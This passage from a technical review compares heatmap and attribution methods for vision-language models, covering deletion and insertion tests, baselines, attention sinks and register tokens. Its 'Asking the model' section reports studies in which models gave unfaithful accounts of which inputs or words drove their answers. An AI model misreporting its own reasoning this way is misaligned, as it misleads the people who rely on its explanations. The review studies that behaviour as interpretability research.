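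When they left out the longer routes, the method's image-only insertion score fell from 0.631 to 0.578.

### Gradients

Grad-CAM uses gradients taken at one chosen layer inside the model, so they show how sharply the output $f$ responds to small changes in that layer's features. If $A_{ic}$ is the strength of feature $c$ at patch $i$, and there are $n$ patches, then the score of patch $i$ is

$$H_i = \max\!\left(0, \sum_c w_c A_{ic}\right), \qquad w_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{ic}}$$

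Suppose one feature responds to crossed strings, and strengthening it would raise the probability of "tennis". That feature gets a positive weight $w_c$, and the patches where it is strong get high scores.

Using Grad-CAM on a transformer requires further choices. The patches in CLIP's last layer do not feed into the matching score, so they have no gradient. Zhao and colleagues therefore had to use the layer before. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of such adaptations, found that researchers often don't fully report which internal values they used or how they handled the tokens. Two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore explain different things.

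Zhao and colleagues developed their own method, Grad-ECLIP, for contrastive models. It uses the contents $v_i$ from the attention formula as features:

$$H_i = \max\!\left(0, \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_c}$$

In this formula, $o$ is the attention output of the token that stands for the whole image, and $\lambda_i$ is a softened attention weight. Zhao and colleagues softened the weights because CLIP's normal weights are close to zero almost everywhere. The same calculation in the text encoder gives a score for each word.

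Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive results, and adds them up from layer to layer. Like rollout, it traces attention through the layers, but its scores also depend on which output is being explained.

A gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change in the input. If the racket and the net are each enough to make the model fully confident in "tennis", fading the racket slightly hardly changes that confidence, so the racket's gradient is close to zero.

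### Contribution relative to a baseline

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this problem by starting from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, and turning it gradually into the real image $x$. The score of pixel $i$ adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

The scores of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference in confidence between the real image and the baseline.

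Shapley values also divide up that difference, but they use whole regions that are either present or absent. They add the regions to the baseline in every possible order and average what region $i$ contributes when its turn comes. For a set $N$ of $n$ regions,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Calculating exact importance scores for Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens would require running the model on $2^{256}$ combinations of tokens, so researchers use a sample of these combinations.

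With two parts the exact calculation is easy, and Yuan and colleagues use it to divide the credit between the whole image and the whole prompt. Let $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ be the drops in the answer's log-probability after masking the image, the text or both. The image's share is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right)$$

If the drops were 2, 3 and 4, for example, the image would get 1.5 and the text 2.5. The table for the tennis photo does not allow this comparison.

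### Searching for a small region

Another approach is to search for the important region directly. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, by Xing and colleagues, adapts a search method called iGOS++ to generative models. Let $\tilde{I}$ be a blurred copy of the photo $I$, and let the heatmap $S$ have a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. The search adjusts $S$ to minimise

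$$f\big(I \odot (1-S) + \tilde{I} \odot S\big) - f\big(\tilde{I} \odot (1-S) + I \odot S\big) + g(S)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is low if blurring the marked region destroys the model's confidence. The second is high if restoring only that region to the blurred photo brings the confidence back. The penalty $g(S)$ favours small regions with smooth values, and an extra part of it, which fades during the search, keeps the first steps stable.

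The original iGOS++ uses two masks, one for blurring and one for restoring. Xing and colleagues merged them, which cut the time per photo from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds but made five of six test scores slightly worse. Chen and colleagues report that iGOS++ marked irrelevant background on LLaVA-1.5, which Xing and colleagues also studied. Chen and colleagues judged this from example images, so some of that background may have mattered to the model.

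A hypothetical model illustrates how much the families can differ. Its confidence in "tennis" is $f = r + n - rn$, where $r$ is 1 if the racket is fully visible and 0 if it is absent, and $n$ is defined the same way for the net. Either object alone is enough for full confidence, and the photo shows both.

| What the method measures | Racket | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of fading the region slightly (gradient) | 0 | 0 |
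| Effect of hiding only this region | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest region that is enough for "tennis" | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest region whose removal changes the answer | 1 | 1 |

All six rows correctly describe the same model. In the fifth row, the racket and the net are interchangeable. A search that combines the last two aims, as iGOS++ does, would mark both regions unless the size penalty were too high. Attention has no row because it depends on how the model computes $f$ internally.

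Most of these methods require access to the model's internals. Attention methods need the attention weights inside the layers, while Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and the search in iGOS++ need gradients. Xing and colleagues had to rewrite the image-cropping step of some models so that gradients could pass through it. For a closed model, a researcher can still hide parts of the input and compare the outputs. Occlusion does this one region at a time, and RISE averages the results of many random masks. If the service returns text without probabilities, the researcher can count how often the answer changes.

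### Deletion and insertion tests

In deletion and insertion tests, researchers run the model again each time they remove the next highest-scored patches from the photo or restore them to a baseline image. They usually keep the original answer fixed and record how probable the model still finds it. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ steps, the score is the average height of the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{f(x^{(k)}) - f(\tilde{I})}{f(I) - f(\tilde{I})}$$

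The fraction is 1 when the model is as confident as on the original photo and 0 when it is as confident as on the baseline. A good heatmap has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. A negative insertion score means that restoring the top patches left the model less confident than it was on the baseline.

Studies differ so much in the details that their scores are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues removed 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps and measured how often CLIP still chose the right label for a photo. Yuan and colleagues instead measured the average probability across all tokens in a long written response.

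A method can also do well on one test and poorly on the other. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIPSurgery, another method for CLIP, did about as well as theirs on insertion but poorly on deletion. Its heatmaps give the whole object nearly equal, high scores. The object therefore returns early in the insertion test, but in the deletion test the most important pixels aren't removed ahead of the rest of the object.

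Xing and colleagues compared four methods on two generative models. The scores below are for MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. Iterated integrated attributions is a variant of integrated gradients that also integrates inside the layers.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5: deletion | LLaVA-1.5: insertion | LLaVA-OneVision: deletion | LLaVA-OneVision: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
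| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| Adapted iGOS++ | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

Iterated integrated attributions came a close second on LLaVA-1.5 but had the worst deletion score on LLaVA-OneVision. So a method that works well on one model may do badly on another. The adapted iGOS++ scored best on both models, but its search minimises nearly the same quantities as the tests measure, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. Xing and colleagues also kept only the questions for which all their models needed the image, 35% of MMVP. When the answer hardly depends on the image, blurring it changes the output too little for the search to work.

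### The choice of baseline image

The baseline determines what counts as absent. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that has the same value in the photo and the baseline, so a black racket scores zero when the baseline is black. A blurred baseline still contains the green of the court, so the colour gets a low score even if the model relies on it.

Xing and colleagues tried three baselines for their search on LLaVA-1.5. On MMVP, the insertion score was 0.811 with a blurred photo, 0.696 with random noise and 0.644 with a blank image. They prefer blurring because a blurred photo still resembles a natural image, and an unnatural image may change the model's output for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. But the insertion test also starts from a baseline, so part of the difference may arise because blurring makes the test easier.

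Replacing a removed image region with more realistic content can make a map agree less with human judgments. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed parts of chest X-rays either by blacking out a box or by having an image editor paint healthy tissue into it. Their method's overlap with doctors' boxes was 37.9% with blacking out and 32.3% with the editor. Blacking out the region the method chose also lowered the probability of the answer far more than blacking out a region of the same size elsewhere, so the presence of a black box alone didn't explain the drop.

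### Turning a written answer into one number

All these formulas take a single output $f$, but a generative model produces a probability for every token in its answer. In an example from Xing and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answers that Leonardo da Vinci created a painting, but names Vincent van Gogh when given a blurred copy. The start of "Leonardo" depends on the picture, but once the model has written it, the remaining tokens of the name are almost as probable without the picture.

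Xing and colleagues therefore measure how much each answer token depends on the image, using the log-likelihood ratio

$$\text{LLR}_t = \log P(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid \tilde{I}, q, y_{<t})$$

They keep the tokens for which this ratio is above a threshold and sum their log-probabilities to get $f$. They always drop the first token, whose probability often falls because it determines how the rest of the sentence goes. On MMVP, this selection gave a deletion score of 0.366 and an insertion score of 0.811, compared with 0.403 and 0.784 for the probability of the whole answer. On another set of questions, the probability of the whole answer gave a slightly better deletion score (0.286 against 0.292).

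Shen's method, GLIMPSE, keeps all the tokens but gives them different weights. It makes one heatmap per answer token and averages the heatmaps with the weights

$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's confidence in token $t$ and $a_t$ is the average relevance of the question's tokens to it.

The two schemes can treat the same token in opposite ways. The model predicts the last piece of "Leonardo" with a confidence close to 1, so GLIMPSE may give it a large weight, while Xing and colleagues discard it because the model would have written it without the picture. Their heatmaps may therefore differ partly because they explain different parts of the answer.

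### The disagreement over VQA-HAT

Xing and colleagues found nearly the same negative rank correlation on VQA-HAT for both of their models (−0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision), and an intersection over union of about 0.01 for both. They also wrote that a model's focus does not need to match human attention. Shen replied that the models had "been viewed through the wrong lens". Shen's figure of +0.25 comes from running GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter model.

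GLIMPSE builds on gradient-weighted attention. In each layer $\ell$, it multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, keeps the positive results and gives more weight to the heads whose attention falls where the gradients are large. This produces a matrix $E_\ell$ for the layer. It then goes through the layers in order and updates a table $R$ of relevance between tokens:

$$R \leftarrow R + (\mathbf{1} + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)R, \qquad \alpha_\ell \propto g_\ell \, e^{\lambda_d \ell}$$

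Here $g_\ell$ is the size of the layer's gradients, and the exponential gives later layers more weight. Shen also ran five simpler methods on the same model and photos. The deletion and insertion scores below cover the top 30% of patches.

| Method | Rank correlation with people | NSS | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | −0.153 | −0.205 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
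| Attention rollout | −0.010 | −0.082 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.485 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.267 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 1.014 | 0.617 | 0.424 |

The model and its answers were the same in every row, so the range from −0.153 to 0.250 comes entirely from the methods. Limiting one method to the last 12 layers raised its correlation from −0.153 to 0.171. A negative correlation like the one Xing and colleagues found can arise without any difference between the models.

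Xing and colleagues could still be right about LLaVA, because Shen never ran iGOS++ on Qwen or GLIMPSE on LLaVA. The photos may also have differed, because Shen used only open-ended questions with at least three human maps. Shen then averaged those maps, which gives a more stable target.

Shen suspects that the negative correlation is an artefact of a search that favours sparse, pixelated heatmaps. Sparsity would explain the tiny overlap with the broad areas that people uncovered, but it is less clear that it explains the negative sign. If most patches had nearly random low scores, the rank correlation would move towards 0, not to −0.20. The two LLaVA models process images differently but got nearly the same score, which suggests that the method or the human maps had a large influence. Running both methods on both models with the same photos would resolve much of this uncertainty.

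Even the higher figure is modest. It is below the 0.458 scored by the plain central spot in the study by Das and colleagues, although that study used a different selection of photos.

### Tuning a method to match people

Shen also removed or changed parts of GLIMPSE to see how much each one mattered.

| Version of GLIMPSE | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.014 | 0.250 |
| Without the confidence of answer tokens | 0.798 | 0.185 |
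| Last 20 layers only | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| Last 20 layers only, without depth weighting | 0.670 | 0.178 |
| All layers, without depth weighting | −0.210 | −0.167 |

(For the fourth row, Shen's text gives an NSS of 0.490.) Without depth weighting, the heatmaps agreed with people less than would be expected by chance. Shen attributes this to noise from the early layers drowning out the useful signal. At the chosen setting of $\lambda_d = 0.2$, each layer gets about 1.22 times the weight of the one before it. The last 20 layers then hold about 98% of the total weight, so it isn't surprising that the method works nearly as well with those layers alone.

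The researcher chooses the depth weighting rather than measuring it in the model. Shen reports the settings that gave the best results and doesn't mention choosing them on separate photos. A method tuned to agree with people may no longer measure the model.

The deletion and insertion scores suggest that it does to some extent. Neither score uses human maps, and GLIMPSE scored best of the six methods on both. The methods that agreed better with people by NSS also tended to do better at deletion. But human maps are a good guide to what this model uses on average, so tuning towards them should also improve the deletion score. The tuning would do the most harm on photos where the model relies on something people would not choose. If the model used the court lines, and a researcher adjusted the layers until the heatmap highlighted the racket, the heatmap would hide the difference between what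 the model used and what people would choose.

Shen doesn't give deletion scores for the altered versions, so it is unknown whether the same depth weighting would perform best on deletion. It would be safer to choose all settings by deletion and insertion scores on one set of photos, and only then compare the heatmaps with human maps on another set.

Shen also mentions that telling the model to find the important regions before answering can produce more concentrated heatmaps. This may be useful in practice, but it changes the model's input, so the heatmap explains a different response.

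### Disagreement on other models and tasks

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites tests in which methods that many people treat as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5 with each other. It argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they explain the same output, use the same baseline and change the input in the same way. Otherwise they compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree.

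Methods that measure similar things agree more closely. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared RISE with HSIC, another method that works by altering the input, on six image-only models. The highest point of the HSIC heatmap usually fell in a region that RISE also scored highly, with median RISE scores from 0.889 to 0.949. But the places people had clicked scored lower with HSIC than with RISE, and the ranking of the six models changed somewhat (a rank correlation of 0.714).

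Researchers usually can't tell which of two disagreeing heatmaps is right, because they don't know which region the model used. Xiong and colleagues partly solved this problem for chest X-rays. They asked six open models questions such as whether an image showed an enlarged heart, and used boxes that experts had drawn around the finding. They kept a question only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor altered the rest of the image. For these questions, the box was necessary for the answer, though it was not always the only evidence the model used.

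The table gives the intersection over union, in per cent, between the heatmaps and these boxes for direct yes-or-no answers on three X-ray collections.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
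| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus (their own method) | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention scored highest among the existing methods on two of the collections, but its regions covered 99.9% to 100% of the expert's box and lay mostly outside it. A box around the entire X-ray would have scored about the same. Gradient-weighted attention scored poorly on VinDr-CXR because the findings there are small, and occlusion scored higher.

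Xiong and colleagues used one fixed threshold to turn heatmaps into boxes, which might have been unfair to some methods. When they tuned the threshold for three methods, the average scores rose to between 25% and 26%, with little difference between the methods. A variant of MedFocus with very broad boxes scored 27.7%, so the tuned heatmaps were no better than marking a large part of the image.

MedFocus blacks out one part of the body at a time, such as the heart or the left lung, and measures how much the answer's probability drops. Its advantage may come partly from using anatomical regions, which tend to resemble the boxes that experts draw. The list of regions also comes from ImaGenome, the collection on which MedFocus did best.

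Results for the same method can also conflict between studies. Rollout had the worst deletion and insertion scores in Shen's test. Yuan and colleagues tested eight methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that reasons in writing before it answers. On two of their six sets of questions, rollout had the second-best insertion score for images, but only the sixth-best deletion score. The two studies used different models and questions and explained different outputs, so neither gives a general ranking of methods.

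### Asking the model

A user can also ask the model which parts of the input mattered. This is easy and works on closed models, but the reply is another model output and may not describe how the model produced its original answer.

Xiong and colleagues included this approach in their X-ray test by asking the models for the region that supported the answer. The overlap with the verified boxes was 8.2%, 2.5% and 7.6% on the three collections. Only two of the 11 existing methods in their test did worse on all three. Passing the models' regions to a program that outlines organs raised the overlap to 37.6%, 8.3% and 21.8%, but many of the resulting regions were very broad.

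*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested claims about whole inputs instead of regions. The researchers gave ten models, including the closed models GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, one or both of two inputs. One task was to name a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary. A model given only the summary had to predict what it would answer if it also had the poster. The researchers then supplied the poster and checked the prediction.

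In the film task, the missing input changed the answer in 70.1% of cases for the median combination of model and condition. The median rate of predicted changes was at most 9.6% in each of the four tasks. The actual rate was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations, and no answers changed in the other two. Part of this gap came from the prompt, which told models they could repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that hint for two models, the median rate of predicted changes in the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, but the predicted rate was still too low in most cases.

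When models answered from both inputs, they also misreported which inputs were necessary. They reported that the summary alone would have led to the same genres in 48.8% of cases, but it did in only 25.5%. They reported that both inputs were necessary in 14.3% of cases, but neither input alone reproduced the answer in 38%.

The evidence on individual words comes from text-only models. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the words that decided a classification, then masked those words and counted how often the answer changed. They did the same with words chosen by attention or gradients. The figures below are for models they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

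| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Highest gradients | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| Marked by people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% |

For two of the three models, masking the words the model named changed its answer less often than masking random words. Before this training, the test was useless for Mistral and Llama-2 because they gave the same answer so often that masking the entire text changed fewer than 2% of their answers.

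*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion, also with text-only models. When judging whether an English film review was positive, most models named words that agreed moderately with those people had marked, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the layers, had a kappa close to 0 in most cases. In masking tests, self-explanations and relevance propagation were about equally faithful.

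Some of that gap in agreement comes from the set-up. Relevance propagation often gave its highest scores to the instructions in the prompt, where people had marked nothing. The models also needed a limit on how many words to name, because without one they named about 80% of the review, while people marked about 30%.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Brandl and Eberle's models were already good at judging reviews. Fayyaz and colleagues' models also did well on one task without extra training, identifying a person's medical occupation, such as surgeon, from a short biography. In that task, for each of the three open models, the words the model named matched people's choices better than the words with the highest gradients did. Yet masking the named words changed the answer less often than masking the high-gradient words for Mistral (19.3% against 30.3%) and Llama-2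 (20.6% against 37.4%), so the words closer to people's choices were a worse guide to what those two models used.

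## Why heatmaps can mark empty background

The brightest patches in a heatmap sometimes lie on sky, a bare wall or a corner of the picture. Each score belongs to a token, and halfway through the network the token at a patch of sky may contain very little information about the sky. A high score there doesn't necessarily mean that the method is wrong or that the model relied on something strange.

"This patch doesn't matter" can therefore mean that the visible content is irrelevant, so the model would give the same answer with a different piece of sky there. It can also mean that the token is irrelevant, so the model would give the same answer if the token were removed. A heatmap drawn over the pixels doesn't distinguish between the two.

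### High-norm tokens in image encoders

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined several image encoders, including OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learns from images without captions). In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patch tokens had a norm (the overall size of a token's numbers) roughly ten times that of the rest. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. They also receive a lot of attention, so they appear as bright spots in attention maps.

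To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only one token from each image.

| What the classifier had to predict | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from a high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The type of aircraft in the photo | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The photo's ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% |

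High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens do. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store global information. So in a photo of a plane, the token for a patch of sky could contain information that identifies the plane.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and confirmed the main results, with two corrections. Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens only in the larger DINOv2 models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small models of other families, and a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one. In one DINOv2 model, bright spots in the attention map did not correspond to high-norm tokens, so filtering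 tokens by norm won't always remove such spots from a heatmap.

The cause is only partly understood. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms in an OpenCLIP model to a few neurons. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the high-norm tokens to any position. This explains how the tokens arise in a trained model but not why training produces such neurons. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) blame "lazy aggregation", in which the encoder uses background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. It can do this because training labels describe the whole image and every patch can exchange information with every other. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the cause an open question.

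### What register tokens change

To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues trained encoders with a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any part of the image. The encoder can store information in the registers and discards them at the end. With registers, the high norms moved from the patches to the added tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, but the researchers generally used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

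Registers hardly changed ImageNet classification accuracy, which rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and fell from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP. They had a much larger effect on a method that finds objects from the encoder's patch features. Its success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP. For OpenCLIP, the method used the values (the content that attention passes on), which were already free of the artefacts. Heatmap methods that take the values into account may therefore be less affected by the artefacts than raw attention is.

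Jiang and colleagues added a register to trained models without retraining them, by appending a token of zeros and moving the activity of the responsible neurons to it. OpenCLIP's accuracy at recognising ImageNet categories stayed at 71.3%. When they set the activity to zero instead of moving it, accuracy dropped by about 20%. So the model depends on this activity, but the activity doesn't have to be in background patches.

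It is less clear that the model needs the stored information. Jiang and colleagues report that a bias added to the attention computation can replace the high-norm token. The token may therefore mainly absorb attention, and the image information it stores may be of little use. In line with this, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that adding the registers to a classifier's usual image features didn't improve its accuracy.

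These artefacts can carry over from the encoder into a generative model. Jiang and colleagues found that the language model in a LLaVA system with a CLIP encoder gave high attention to the encoder's high-norm tokens. Adding a register to the encoder removed these spots from the attention map, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The language model never received the register, so it apparently did not need the information the register contained.

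Many current models still lack this fix. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that SigLIP2, an encoder that many recent vision-language models use, has more severe outliers than DINOv2 and that its released versions have no trained registers.

### Attention sinks in generative models

Generative models can also develop such spots in their language part. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) plotted attention from individual words to the image in LLaVA-1.5. Some of the brightest patches were the same for "knife" and "cup", and those patches contained neither object. Language models are known to give a lot of attention to certain tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. These tokens are called attention sinks, and Kang and colleagues named these image patches visual attention sinks.

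To identify them, they used the fact that sinks have extreme values in a few fixed positions of the token's list of numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, these are positions 1415 and 2533, for the start marker and the visual sinks alike. If $x$ is a token with $m$ numbers and $D$ is the set of these positions, the test value is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} x_k^2}}$$

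Kang and colleagues counted a token as a sink if this value was at least 20. In one set of photos, 90.5% of the visual sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens, which is a modest difference.

The researchers then blocked attention from the text to the sinks. LLaVA's accuracy at judging whether an object was in a photo barely changed, but it dropped clearly when they blocked the same number of random visual tokens. They also moved 60% of the sinks' attention to the other visual tokens, in attention heads that seemed to focus on the image. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on one set of questions about photos and from 3.3% to 9.3% on MMVP. When they did this in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers. They moved attention from text sinks as well as visual ones, so the improvement doesn't show how much the visual sinks alone had lowered accuracy.

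The best figures for how much attention visual sinks take come from Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They tested ten newer models on questions about small details in large photos. They counted a visual token as a sink if it was outside the object in question and got at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention to the image were split equally among its tokens. In the layer where sinks were strongest, they took 24% to 81% of the attention to the image in seven models and at most 12% in the other three. Two of the InternVL models have the same image encoder but different language models. Sinks took 2% of the attention in one and 24% in the other, which suggests that the language model is responsible for the difference.

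The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ in the attention formula are the query and the key. Zhang and colleagues found that a visual sink's key points in almost the same direction as the key of the main text sink. When they gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the image's attention. To remove a sink, they changed only the part of its key that lies in this direction:

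$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m_u\right)\hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the text sink's key, and $m_u$ is the median of $k \cdot \hat{u}$ over all visual tokens. The token keeps its content but no longer attracts unusual attention. The table shows the effect on five of the models with sinks.

| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Brightest patch on the object, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Same answer after the edit |
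|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0%, 47% | 73%, 73% | 99% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0%, 72% | 71%, 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0%, 16% | 50%, 50% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1%, 0% | 68%, 65% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 81% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 36% | 78% |

In the first three models, the raw attention map was never brightest on the object, yet removing the sinks changed few answers. The sinks' attention went back to the text sink, not to the object, which became the brightest patch only because the sinks no longer outranked it. Sinks can take so much attention with so little effect because their value vectors are small. At the peak layer of the full-attention models with sinks, they held 29% to 77% of the image's attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output.

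The Gemma-4 models are an exception. In most of their layers, tokens can attend only to nearby tokens, and the text sink is too far from the question. A few visual tokens act as sinks instead, but their values are of normal size and make up most of these layers' attention output. Removing them changed more answers and didn't clean up the map. So an attention spot on an empty wall can be irrelevant in one model and important in another.

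Zhang and colleagues also forced the freed attention onto the image. This raised attention to the object by up to 2.6 times but didn't improve accuracy, which conflicts with the gains that Kang and colleagues report. The difference may come from the models or from the heads that Kang and colleagues selected. Cleaning the map did help find the right part of the photo. When Qwen3-VL-8B became uncertain, the researchers gave it an enlarged crop of the region with the most attention. The crop missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% with the cleaned one.

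In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that some visual sinks are useful. They studied tokens that already had high norms in the image encoder, typically three to five per image. In LLaVA, these tokens received about seven times as much attention as the rest, and their extreme values were in different positions from those Kang and colleagues had used. When the language model was made to turn single tokens into words, the high-norm tokens often produced the main object, such as "cat". Models given only these tokens did well on questions about a simple image as a whole, but removing the tokens improved results on questions about details.

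This contradicts the other two studies less than it seems to. Kang and colleagues tested for sinks that arise in the language model, and Zhang and colleagues' high cutoff may exclude many of the encoder's tokens. A summary of the whole image is also least useful for questions about small details.

The effect of sinks also depends on the layer. *SAGE* (2026) found that attention in early and late layers tends to fall on the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers depends more on the question. Averaging attention over all layers therefore mixes sinks with more informative patterns, and attention rollout has a similar problem.

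### Reversed maps from CLIP

A simple way to make a heatmap for CLIP is to compare each patch's final features with the features of a caption, such as "cat". Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that the background usually scored higher than the object named in the caption. They subtracted the average background score from the average object score, on a scale from −100% to 100%. The result was negative for all five CLIP models they tested on all four datasets, ranging from −9.9% to −27.9%.

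The errors in these maps are at least partly systematic. An earlier paper, *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), introduced a simple correction called reversed CLIP, which changed the difference from −27.9% to +27.9% for one model in Li and colleagues' comparison. The earlier paper attributed the problem to the step that pools the patches into one set of features for the whole image. Li and colleagues attribute it to self-attention, which mixes content between patches that show different things. CLIP's training rewards only a correct match for the whole image, so the features at the cat's position don't have to describe the cat.

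Their correction, CLIP Surgery, replaces the match between queries and keys with a match between the values themselves:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(s\,QK^{\top})\,V \quad\longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $s$ is a scaling factor. Each patch now gathers content mainly from patches similar to itself. The new computation runs alongside the original and skips the feed-forward layers, which Li and colleagues found push the features away from the correct label. They also subtract features common to all labels, because an empty caption produced many of the same stray spots as a real one. On one dataset, the difference between object and background rose from −16.7% to 31.2% with the new attention, and to 34.3% when they added the subtraction.

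The corrected map locates objects better, but this doesn't make it a better explanation of CLIP's decision. Li and colleagues scored it against object outlines, and CLIP still computes the matching score in its original way. The uncorrected map is no more reliable as an explanation. In CLIP's transformer versions, deleting the final patch tokens wouldn't change the matching score, which doesn't use them. A reversed map therefore doesn't show that CLIP recognised the cat from the carpet. The carpet's pixels could still matter, because earlier layers may have passed information from them to the token that represents the whole image.

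### Changing the pixels, then removing the token

Suppose a heatmap of the tennis photo is brightest on a patch of sky. To find out why, a researcher can first replace the patch with different but equally plain content and measure the probability of "tennis" again. The researcher can then restore the photo and stop other tokens from attending to the token at that position.

| Changing the pixels | Removing the token | Likely explanation |
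|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | The token attracts attention but passes on almost nothing |
| No effect | Answer changes | The token stores information or absorbs attention that would otherwise go elsewhere |
| Answer changes | No effect | Other tokens have already picked up the patch's content |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model probably uses the background as evidence |

The new content has to be plain because high-norm tokens tend to occur in uniform patches. If the researcher paints a crowd over the sky, the high norm may move to another patch, and the two steps would then test different things. Several high-norm tokens may also hold the same information, so it is safer to test removing them together as well as one at a time.

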